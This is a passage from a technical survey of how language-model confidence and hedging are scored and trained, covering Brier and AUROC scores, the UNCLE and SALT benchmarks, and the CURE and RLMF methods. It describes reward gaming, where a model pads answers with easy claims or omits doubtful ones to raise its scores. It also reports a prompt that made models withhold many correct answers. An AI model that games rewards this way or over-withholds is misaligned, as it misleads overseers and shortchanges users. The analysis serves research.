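Experiments with readers are slow, and a developer comparing many versions of an assistant can't run one for each version. Most researchers therefore compute scores from the answers. They check whether the confidence in each claim matches its accuracy, or whether the claim's wording matches the model's own confidence.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

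*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. A program sorts claims into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and calculates

ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (the bin's share of all claims) × |share of its claims that are true − their average confidence|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the claims are binned. The botanist answer has an ECE of 0.26 with ten bins of equal width, but 0.03 with two bins split at 0.5, because the six claims above 0.5 have an average confidence of 0.83 and five of them are true. Eight claims are far too few for this score, but a larger sample wouldn't fix its main weakness. An answer can get a perfect ECE of zero by giving every claim the same confidence, in this case 0.75, since six of the eight are true.

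The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a claim's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. The claim about the job in Edinburgh is true and has a confidence of 0.70, so it adds 0.30², or 0.09. The wrong birth year has a confidence of 0.60, so it adds 0.60², or 0.36. The eight squares add up to 0.8675, and dividing by eight gives a Brier score of 0.108.

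*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination by pairing each true claim with each false one. It is the share of pairs in which the true claim is marked as more certain, with a tie counting as half. For the botanist answer, the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92.

| Confidence given to the eight claims | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.108 | 0.92 |
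| The model's own, halved | 0.286 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 for every claim | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 for every claim | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Halving the confidence figures leaves the AUROC unchanged but gives a worse Brier score than marking every claim as certain. A developer needs both scores to see that the figures rank the claims well and are wrong only in their level.

### Why the Brier score favours honest confidence

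Suppose a claim has a probability *q* of being true and the assistant gives it a confidence of *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*. The assistant therefore gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

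The proof depends on squaring the gap. Without the square, the expected score would be *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which equals *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. If *q* is above 0.5, this score falls as *p* rises, so the assistant would get the best score by claiming certainty. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, an honest 0.60 would score 0.48, and an overstated 1.00 would get a better score of 0.40.

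The same algebra shows how the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For a group of claims that all have confidence *p*, let *q* be the share that are true. The group's average score is again (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the calibration error. The second is small when nearly all the claims in the group are true or nearly all are false, which requires good discrimination. When every claim gets 0.75, the calibration error is zero, so the whole score of 0.1875 comes from the second term, 0.75 × 0.25.

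### Ranking claims within one answer

A high AUROC doesn't always mean that confidence helps the reader of a particular answer. Suppose an assistant writes ten claims about Darwin, gives each a confidence of 0.95 and gets nine right. It then writes ten claims about an obscure botanist, gives each 0.50 and gets five right. If a developer pools the twenty claims, the AUROC is 0.74, within the typical range for published work. But within each answer it is 0.50, because the confidence never varies.

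*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls the pooled figure macro-AUROC and the figure for comparisons within an answer micro-AUROC. Micro-AUROC is closer to what a curator needs when deciding which of the botanist's details to look up. It is undefined for an answer whose claims are all true or all false, so a developer should also report how many answers it leaves out.

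Some earlier work still scored the answer as a whole, but in more detail. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models estimate the probability of each level of correctness, such as a 70% chance that an answer is 80% correct. This removes the ambiguity of a single percentage, but the reader still can't tell which parts of the answer are wrong.

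### Turning wording into a number

These formulas need a number in place of a word like "probably". That number, the claim's decisiveness, is how likely the claim sounds to a reader. Researchers could ask readers for it, but most ask a language model because a test can involve tens of thousands of claims.

The judge's instructions matter a great deal. Yona and colleagues found in 2024 that their judge, Gemini Ultra, generally agreed with a survey of how people read common hedges. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) put hedges into 300 short answers and compared several judges and prompts with the same survey. The 2024 scoring setup correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, while the paper's own prompt, used with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a correlation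 of 0.88 on short answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.63 on longer texts.

Longer texts may be difficult to score partly because the judge has to combine two scales. Gani and colleagues asked the judge to rate how assertive a statement is and included scored examples in the prompt. "Probably born in Épinal" gets 0.689, close to the probability people attach to "probably". But a scientific statement that some losses are "likely" to play key roles gets 0.267, and nobody would take that "likely" to mean a 27% chance. The ratings probably came from different studies, one about probability and the other about how forceful a text sounds. To measure faithfulness, researchers need a probability, because they subtract the model's confidence from it.

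Judges can also apply a hedge to claims it doesn't cover. Gani and colleagues had their judges rate each passage as a whole, so one "I think" would lower the score of every claim in the passage.

### Faithfulness and cMFG

The faithfulness score measures how closely decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence. With no hedges, the botanist answer scores 0.72. If the assistant writes "probably" for the job in Edinburgh, "better than even" for the birth year, "about even" for the letter to Darwin and "probably not" for the medal, the answer scores 0.945, using the values that Gani and colleagues list for these phrases. Putting "probably" in front of all eight claims scores 0.79, which is better than no hedges but doesn't show the reader which claims are weaker.

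A model's average faithfulness also depends heavily on how confident it is. If it never hedges, its score equals its average confidence, so a very confident model scores high without marking any uncertainty. To compare models more fairly, Yona and colleagues introduced *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and average the ten results. A model that never hedges gets about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and its cMFG across all ten is about 0.5.

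Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. They say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. This is true if the level is always 0 or 1, but levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A model that described every answer as having an even chance of being right would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would always be 0.5 and the average distance from 0.5 to a confidence between 0 and 1 is 0.25. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than never hedging, but a higher score doesn't necessarily show that the hedges are in the right places.

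By this measure, published results are poor:

| Test | No request to hedge | Asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Five models on two sets of short questions (2024) | 0.52–0.57 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Sixteen models, averaged over ten datasets (2025) | 0.36–0.54 | 0.50–0.62 |

The second row comes from Liu and colleagues. For the right-hand column, they used the best of several prompts for each model and dataset. All of these figures are below 0.75, the score a model could get by giving every answer the same hedge.

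A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence can help expose uniform hedging. Liu and colleagues calculated one for each model from its averages on different datasets and prompts. For 14 of the 16 models, it was between −0.22 and 0.23, so on the whole, the models didn't sound less sure in the tests where they were less confident.

Faithfulness scores also can't replace the scores based on truth. The correlation between cMFG and the Brier score was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.04 to 0.66. Since a lower Brier score is better, the models tended to hedge more faithfully where their confidence was a worse guide to the truth, although the correlation wasn't significant for several models.

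*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) still describes cMFG as the typical measure for a dataset. cMFG suits short answers better than long ones because it sorts whole answers, not individual claims, by confidence. It would put the botanist answer in the bin for its average confidence, 0.72, and would still score it 0.79 if every claim were marked "probably". Liu and Cohan average over sentences, so a sentence with five claims and one hedge produces a single gap.

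### UNCLE

When two models write freely about the same person, they choose different facts, so their hedging is hard to compare. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by listing the facts to cover in each prompt. One prompt asks for an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. Each fact also has a short question of its own, with a reference answer from Wikidata. The benchmark has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

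To find out what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask each short question five times. If all five answers are wrong, they class the fact as unknown. The model then answers the long question, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o sorts its treatment of each fact into correct, incorrect or uncertain. Yang and colleagues calculate five percentages from the results:

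- **Factual accuracy:** the share of facts stated without a hedge that are correct.
- **Uncertain accuracy:** the share of hedged facts that are unknown to the model.
- **Unknown to uncertain:** the share of unknown facts that the model hedges.
- **Known to correct:** the share of known facts that it states correctly.
- **Expression accuracy:** the share of all facts that are either known and stated correctly or unknown and hedged.

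The ten models, released in 2023 and 2024, stated 79% to 96% of known facts correctly in long answers but hedged only 0.8% to 6.0% of unknown ones. The range was similar for short questions, at 0.5% to 5.4%. Expression accuracy can hide this failure because most facts count as known for the stronger models. GPT-4 scored 75% on it while hedging only 6% of its unknown facts.

The hedges were also often misplaced. The published percentages imply what share of the facts each model lacked, and the same share of randomly placed hedges would fall on those facts.

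| Model | Unknown facts it hedged | Hedges that were on unknown facts | Expected from random hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 13.8% | About 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 8.3% | 13–25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 40.0% | About 23% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 57.8% | About 51% |

The range for Claude is wide because its results on long and short questions imply different numbers. GPT-4's hedges were no better placed than random ones, and Claude's were worse. Llama's were clearly better than random, but it used so few that a reader would have missed nearly every gap in its knowledge. Qwen has the highest percentage in the third column mainly because it lacked knowledge of half the facts.

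UNCLE counts a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one of five answers, which may make hedges look worse than they are. The model gives the botanist's correct birth year, 1847, in four of twenty answers, so the chance that at least one of five new answers is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. UNCLE would usually class the year as known and count "I think 1841" as a misplaced hedge, even though 1841 is wrong. This can't explain the low share of unknown facts that the models hedged, because they got all five answers wrong for those facts.

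### Errors in automatic fact-checking

UNCLE can compare each fact with a reference answer. For most long answers there is none, so researchers have a language model check the claims against documents or search results, and it makes mistakes. Amit and colleagues worked out what random mistakes do to AUROC. If half the claims are true and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, then

measured AUROC ≈ true AUROC − *e* × (2 × true AUROC − 1).

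If one label in ten is wrong at random, a perfect method appears to score 0.90. Methods with true scores of 0.90 and 0.80 appear to score 0.82 and 0.74, so random errors also narrow the gap between a good method and a mediocre one.

Errors that the checker shares with the model can do the opposite and make confidence look better than it is. If the checker also has the wrong birth year for the botanist, 1841, it will label that claim true and miss the kind of mistake that a reader most needs to hear about. The medal is then the only false claim, and it has the lowest confidence of the eight. The AUROC rises from 0.92 to a perfect 1.00, and the Brier score improves from 0.108 to 0.083.

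### SALT

Amit and colleagues avoid the fact-checker with SALT, a benchmark that generates tasks that each have one exact answer made up of many parts. The main analysis uses six tasks: two kinds of matrix product, predicting the output of a program, logical deduction, converting a DNA sequence into its complement, and listing in order every word of one category in a passage. A program checks each part, such as one number in a matrix, by comparing it with the right answer character by character. SALT can generate new problems indefinitely, so a model can't have memorized them.

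The main results cover more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and over 50,000 parts. Within a single answer, many models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70 for individual parts, where 0.5 is guessing. When Amit and colleagues pooled the answers, confidence ranked whole lines, such as matrix rows, significantly better than it ranked individual parts. A model's confidence might therefore help someone find the row that contains a mistake but not the wrong number in it.

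ECE also rose along the answer, from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end, with average token probability as the confidence. A single figure for the whole answer would not show this rise. Amit and colleagues reduced ECE by replacing each confidence with the measured accuracy at similar confidence levels, but this made the ranking worse, much as giving every claim about the botanist a confidence of 0.75 does.

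Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but less able to rank their own mistakes. The size of the decline in ranking is uncertain because the paper's main text reports a 23% fall in AUROC, while an appendix reports median falls of about 5% for models trained to reason and 2% for models only told to reason step by step.

SALT tested only token probabilities and stated confidence, so these results are a warning about those two kinds of estimate. It didn't test hedges or counting support in fresh answers, which usually works better on biographies. Multiplying matrices is also quite unlike recalling a botanist's life. The methods that ranked best on SALT also tended to rank best on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the SALT rankings agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning.

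Scoring takes some judgement even when the answers are exact. SALT compares parts by position, so if a model omits the first animal in a list, every later animal counts as wrong. When Amit and colleagues lined up the matching parts first, measured accuracy rose, especially in the logic task. They keep the strict version because a right number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake, but order would rarely matter in a list of facts about a botanist.

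### Answers of different lengths

An assistant can improve its scores by adding obvious true claims. Suppose it adds ten to the botanist answer, each with a confidence of 0.99 and no hedge. The Brier score falls from 0.108 to 0.048 and the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.97. If nothing in the answer has a hedge, faithfulness rises from 0.72 to 0.87. But the assistant has marked the original eight claims no better, and the reader has to get through more text to find the two errors.

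Leaving out difficult material can have the same effect. Yona and colleagues excluded refusals from their 2024 scores, since a refusal contains no claim to score. Models refused about 1% of questions normally and 10% when asked to hedge, so the scores for the two conditions covered slightly different questions.

The averaging method also affects the score. If a developer pools all claims, an answer with fifty claims counts five times as much as one with ten. If the developer scores each answer first and then averages the scores, a single claim in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. UNCLE's fixed list of facts avoids most of these problems but tests a less natural kind of question. For open questions, a developer could compare two versions of an assistant only on the claims both make, and report separately how many claims each one added or omitted.

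### Which estimate of confidence to use

Scores based on truth need a label for each claim, but faithfulness scores need an estimate of the model's confidence, and researchers estimate it in different ways. If 30% of fresh answers support the claim about the botanist's medal and none contradict it, the claim's confidence is 1.00 under Yona and colleagues' method, which counts contradictions, and 0.30 under Liu and colleagues' method, which counts support. Stating the claim without a hedge would therefore score 1.00 or 0.30 for faithfulness, depending on the method.

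Gani and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in June 2026. They studied reasoning models and scored the text these models write while working through a problem, step by step. For each step, they estimated confidence in three ways:

- **Hidden states:** a method called RCC combines token probabilities with the model's internal activity and carries some of the confidence from earlier steps forward.
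- **Token probabilities:** a method called DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours its leading candidates for the next token.
- **Repeated continuations:** the model restarts from the same point ten times, and a small model judges how many of the new continuations agree with the original step.

The table gives average scores on five sets of problems for the two models in the main comparison. The score is cMFG*, a variant of cMFG in which higher is still better.

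| Model | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Repeated continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

The step-by-step rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, 0.21 from hidden states and 0.16 from repeated continuations. DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the first two estimates and QwQ-32B by the third, even though all three are applied to the same text. Gani and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should use several estimates, but a developer then has to decide what to do when the estimates conflict.

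Some of the disagreement may come from scaling. DeepConf's raw values can be greater than 1, so Gani and colleagues divide them by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 from the range they saw in early experiments. A raw value of 6 becomes a confidence of 0.75. Dividing by 10 would have made it 0.60 and changed the gaps between confidence and wording. Rank correlations are much less sensitive to this choice.

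The change from cMFG to cMFG* also affects what a score means. Reasoning models' confidence often falls in a narrow range, which leaves some of cMFG's ten bins empty. If a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1.0 and a program counts the six empty bins as zero, even a perfectly faithful model scores only 0.4. For cMFG*, Gani and colleagues put an equal number of examples in each bin and weight each bin by the range of confidence it covers. This is fairer to the faithful model, but a model that never hedges no longer scores 0.5. If its confidence is spread between 0.6 and 1.0, it would score about 0.8.

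Gani and colleagues included an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for comparison. On competition mathematics, it scored 0.91, with an average confidence of 0.94 by the hidden-state estimate and an average decisiveness of 0.97. It could get that score by being highly confident and decisive almost throughout.

A model can also score well on cMFG* while being wrong nearly all the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 6% correctly. Its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on the three versions of cMFG*.

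## Training models to mark uncertainty

A developer can use any of these scores as a training target. Flaws in the score then matter more, because training rewards whatever raises the score, whether or not the hedges improve. The developer also has to undo earlier training that discouraged hedging.

### Why models rarely hedge

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers included any wording about certainty. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a hedge. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the wording was of some use in judging accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

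The preference for confident phrases seems to come from a late stage of training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the GPT-3 family, the two versions from before this stage hedged more often than they used confident phrases, while the version from after it used confident phrases more often than it hedged.

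Zhou and colleagues also gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters seem to have preferred plain statements.

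The difference in the raters' choices is small and may not come from a dislike of hedging. Writers hedge when they know less, so the hedged answers may have been worse. The reward model's scores avoid this problem because the question stays the same while the opening changes. But an opening such as "I think it's" is not a complete answer, so its score is only a rough guide to how a reward model would score a hedged paragraph.

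Tests of accuracy are another cause. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that common training objectives reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model that is 30% sure of the year of the botanist's medal gains 0.3 points on average by giving that year and nothing by saying "I don't know". This explains guessing better than it explains the lack of hedging, since a grader that looks only for the right year gives "1847" and "I think 1847" the same mark.

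### Asking for hedges in the prompt

The simplest way to get a model to mark its uncertainty is to ask for it in the prompt. The MetaFaith prompt tells a model that it is highly aware of its own confidence and should hedge to match. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, which introduces a training method called RLMF, uses this prompt as a baseline on ten datasets. The prompt raised the faithfulness score (cMFG*) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.67 and that of Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.63, but lowered their accuracy by three and four percentage points, respectively. With a similar prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. All of these scores are below the 0.75 that a model could earn by using the same hedge everywhere if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

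A prompt can also make a model far too cautious. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain and asked them questions from PopQA, many about obscure people and works. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. The researchers then made the models guess at the questions they had declined. GPT-5 mini had withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones.

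Their own prompt includes a request for a confidence figure, principles such as telling the truth, and a score for each outcome. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0.4. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones. If *q* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 2*q* − 1, which is more than 0.4 when *q* is above 0.7. A model with calibrated confidence that followed this scoring would therefore get at least 70% of the answers it gave right. GPT-5 mini got about 65% right, so the scoring influenced its choices but didn't set a reliable threshold.

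For GPT-5 mini, collecting confidence figures and having a program discard the answers with the lowest ones worked slightly better than the payoff prompt. At the same number of answers, 32% were wrong with the program and 36% with the prompt. The payoff prompt did better on the other two models. These were all short questions, so the results don't show whether a prompt can get a model to hedge the right claims within a paragraph.

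### Learning from examples

A developer can instead train the model on answers that contain suitable hedges. In 2024, Band and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs in response to the same request. A second model merged them into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. The researchers then trained Llama to write the merged paragraph directly.

For the botanist, the counts from twenty answers might produce this paragraph: "She was almost certainly a botanist, born in Scotland. I'm about 60% sure that she was born in 1841, and there's perhaps a 30% chance that she won a medal in 1889." After training on many such paragraphs, the model can write hedged answers without generating twenty drafts. But the examples only teach it how often it repeats a claim, and it can often repeat a false one.

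Training on examples can also teach a narrow style. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method, adds hedges to training answers with simple sentence templates. In the RLMF comparison, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 0.66 for faithfulness and Qwen3-8B scored 0.67, about the same as or slightly better than with the MetaFaith prompt. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%, and in longer answers the model kept repeating the same phrases.

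Training on examples is also an imprecise way to teach a model to state its confidence as a number. The model learns to predict the next word of each example, so where the example has "30%", "90%" counts as no worse an error than "40%". Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model writes itself, so the score can depend on how far the stated confidence is from the right value.

### Rewarding answers that help a reader forecast

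Band and colleagues took this second step too. They wanted to reward paragraphs from which a reader could make calibrated forecasts, but asking people for forecasts throughout training would have been slow and expensive. They trained small models to act as the reader instead. For the botanist, one round of training would go like this:

1. The developer takes a question with a known answer, such as the year of the botanist's birth, and turns it into a request for a paragraph about her.
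2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. One small model lists every possible answer to the question that appears in the paragraph, and another gives each a probability.
4. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It loses some reward if the probabilities don't add up to 1, or if its writing drifts too far from the model trained on examples.

The correct birth year is 1847. If the paragraph gives 1841 a 60% chance and 1847 a 20% chance, the reward is ln 0.2, or −1.61. If it gives each year a 50% chance, the reward is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it states 1841 as fact, the reader gives 1847 zero probability, and the reward is ln 0, or minus infinity. A paragraph without a birth year earns the same reward, because the reader finds no answer in it, so the model can't protect its score by omitting the year. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average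 when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

Band and colleagues trained the model on trivia questions and compared it with a version of Llama 2 7B trained only for accuracy. Readers' forecasts based on the new model's paragraphs were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This was true for both simulated readers and people. The researchers told the people to ignore anything they already knew about the question. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. Calibration was about as good as GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was right far more often, so a model can be well calibrated without being highly accurate.

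The model also wrote better calibrated biographies of 500 people, a task it hadn't trained on. The researchers were surprised that even the version trained only on examples made more accurate claims than the version trained for accuracy. They attributed this to a larger share of claims that were correct but less precise. In a biography of the car designer Rory Byrne, for instance, the model marked as "certain" the claim that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. The training may have encouraged such vague claims, because it tested each paragraph with a question about one fact and didn't score the other claims.

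The models in this study are now old, but its reward is still useful because it accounts for omissions. Many later methods score only the claims a model makes.

### Why a calibration reward is not enough

Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 minus the Brier score of its answer. The botanist answer gets a reward of 0.892 with the model's own confidence in each of the eight claims. If the model writes only "She was a botanist, born in Scotland", which keeps just C1 and C2 at 0.95 confidence each, it gets 0.998, even though it leaves out four true claims.

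The model reports its confidence honestly in both answers. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes the claim is fixed, but a model writing a long answer also chooses which claims to make. If a claim has probability *q* of being true, honest confidence earns an average reward of 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.75 when *q* is 0.5 and close to 1 when the claim is almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Each doubtful claim therefore lowers the average, however well the model hedges it. The model could even raise its average by adding a perfectly calibrated but useless claim, such as "There is no chance that she was a Norwegian admiral".

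Adding up the rewards instead of averaging them causes the opposite problem. Every honestly marked claim adds at least 0.75, so the model can increase its total reward by writing as many claims as possible.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't fix the short answer either, since all of its claims are true. Rewarding coverage, for example by counting true claims, would favour stating all eight claims, including the two false ones. A reward has to balance accuracy and coverage, and one way is to subtract points for each claim. The scores in the last column of the table give 1 point for each true claim and subtract 0.6 for every claim, true or false.

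| Claims stated | Average calibration reward | Share true | Number true | Reward with a cost of 0.6 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | 0.998 | 100% | 2 | 0.8 |
| C1 to C5 | 0.977 | 100% | 5 | 2.0 |
| C1 to C8 | 0.892 | 75% | 6 | 1.2 |

With the charge, the five-claim answer is the best of these, since it has no errors and still includes the job in Edinburgh. A claim with probability *q* of being right is worth *q* − 0.6 on average, so the model gains by including any claim it has more than a 60% chance of getting right. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this charge in a training method called CURE.

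The penalty doesn't stop a model from adding easy claims that nobody asked for. "Botanists study plants" would earn 0.4 points, the same as the claim that the botanist was born in Scotland. CURE therefore also checks whether the claims are relevant to the question. An answer that fails this check scores −1, however many points its claims earned.

### CURE

Liu and Wang train the model to reason about a question and then list its claims, with a confidence beside each one. Their main tests use Llama 3.1 8B, and the training has three stages:

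1. **Write claims that someone can check.** The model learns the format from 2,987 examples. A fact-checking program compares the claims in these examples with search results, and a larger model corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, can be checked on their own and match the reasoning.
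2. **Learn the confidences.** The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the researchers take the one with the worst Brier score. The larger model corrects its confidences but leaves its claims alone. The trained model then learns to prefer the corrected version, using a method called direct preference optimization.
3. **Learn to make true claims.** Reinforcement learning applies the reward of 1 point per true claim minus 0.6 per claim. It adjusts only the wording of the claims, so that it won't undo what the model has learned about confidence.

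The first stage addresses claims like the one in this example. A model was asked to continue the series "hydrogen, lithium, boron" and wrote, "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", with a confidence of 0.99. Liu and Wang object that a fact-checker can't tell which series the claim means. The claim is also false, because hydrogen, lithium and boron are elements 1, 3 and 5.

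They keep the second and third stages separate because training on both goals at once made the model overconfident. When they added a Brier term for each claim to the reward for true claims, about 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. As the model became more accurate, most of its claims were true, so high confidence usually increased the reward.

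The way the training compared answers made this worse. Like many current methods, it used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The answers make different claims, and their scores differ mainly because some contain more true ones. This makes the effect of better confidence estimates hard to detect. The second stage of CURE instead compares two versions of an answer that contain the same claims and differ only in confidence.

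The combined reward also weakens the charge for each claim. With honest confidence and a charge of 0.6, a claim is worth

*q* + 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − 0.6 = *q*² + 0.4

on average. Even a claim that is certain to be false adds 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of zero. Adding a calibration reward to an accuracy reward can therefore bring back the incentive to pad.

The table compares CURE with the untrained model and with L2RF, a method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance but not calibration. FactBench contains questions that tend to produce errors, and LongFact contains prompts that require detailed answers on many topics. The untrained model's confidence scores come from its token probabilities.

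| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, L2RF | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| True claims, CURE | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |
| Discrimination, untrained model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Discrimination, CURE | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

CURE made more accurate claims on all three tests, but its discrimination was modest and, on biographies, slightly worse than the untrained model's. CURE's calibration error on biographies was also higher, at 0.189 against 0.124. Liu and Wang explain that the untrained model made many errors on biographies and gave uniformly low confidence. That could account for the untrained model's low calibration error but not its discrimination, which depends on how the claims rank by confidence.

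The share of true claims in biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7% after the second stage, even though that stage compares answers that make the same claims. Liu and Wang take similar gains on FactBench as a sign that learning calibrated confidence also helps a model write true claims. Some of the rise may instead come from their filter, which removes claims with a confidence below 0.8 from the final answer. They report that, on a separate test, the answers still covered about as many of the expected facts as the untrained model's did.

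The final answer shows the confidence beside each remaining claim, but at this cutoff every figure is between 0.8 and 1. The answer would omit the botanist's job in Edinburgh, at 0.70, instead of hedging it. A lower cutoff would keep that claim and give the reader a wider range of confidences to compare.

Training also can't supply facts that the model lacks. Liu and Wang repeated the process with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, and its share of true claims on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4%. But on biographies, only 24.6% of its claims were true even after training. Its discrimination there was 0.672, about the same as Llama's, so its confidences were about as useful for ranking claims, even though most of the claims were false.

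### Rewarding faithful confidence

Liu and Wang train a model's stated confidence to match the truth, while RLMF mainly trains it to match how consistently the model repeats itself. In RLMF, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and a separate model later turns the scores into hedges. The reward weights follow a similar scheme from LoVeC, a 2025 method that used reinforcement learning to improve the confidence scores models state in long answers.

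For each answer, the reward in RLMF is

12 × faithfulness + calibration + accuracy + format.

Faithfulness is the average of 1 − (*c* − *g*)² over the sentences, where *c* is the stated confidence and *g* is the confidence estimated from repeated answers. Calibration is 1 minus the squared gap between the average stated confidence and the answer's correctness, which is 1 or 0. Accuracy is also 1 or 0, and the format terms penalize answers with missing or broken confidence tags. In an early test on Llama 3.1 8B, the squared gap gave a faithfulness score of 0.65, slightly better than the 0.62 and 0.61 from two formulas adapted from LoVeC.

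The "metacognitive feedback" comes from asking the model to judge its own work. After each answer, it predicts how faithful its confidences were, from 0 to 1. The program compares this prediction with the share of sentences in which the stated and estimated confidences differed by less than 0.10. If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies that part of the training signal by

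1 + [1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²].

A perfect prediction doubles the signal, but predicting 0.9 when the actual figure is 0.5 still multiplies it by 1.84. The formula therefore gives much more weight to faithful answers in general, and only a little extra to those the model judged accurately.

The researchers trained each model on 2,000 PopQA questions, half from those where the model had rated its own hedging highest and half from those where it had rated its hedging lowest. The table gives average results over ten datasets for two of the four models.

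| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Same training without the self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, confidence as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

These scores are clearly above the 0.75 that a uniform hedge could get, and accuracy didn't fall. RLMF's largest reported improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, 63%, was for Qwen. Ordinary training made Qwen slightly less faithful. The researchers report that ordinary training often produced models that wrote gibberish, so the 63% partly reflects a failed baseline. For Llama, the improvement was about 9%.

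The paper stresses that the method works on ten datasets after reinforcement learning on only one, but the models were first trained on 1,800 examples drawn from all ten, each with confidences estimated from repeated answers. Without these examples, Llama scored about 0.8 and Qwen about 0.69. The evidence that the skill carries over to new tasks is therefore good for Llama and weaker for Qwen.

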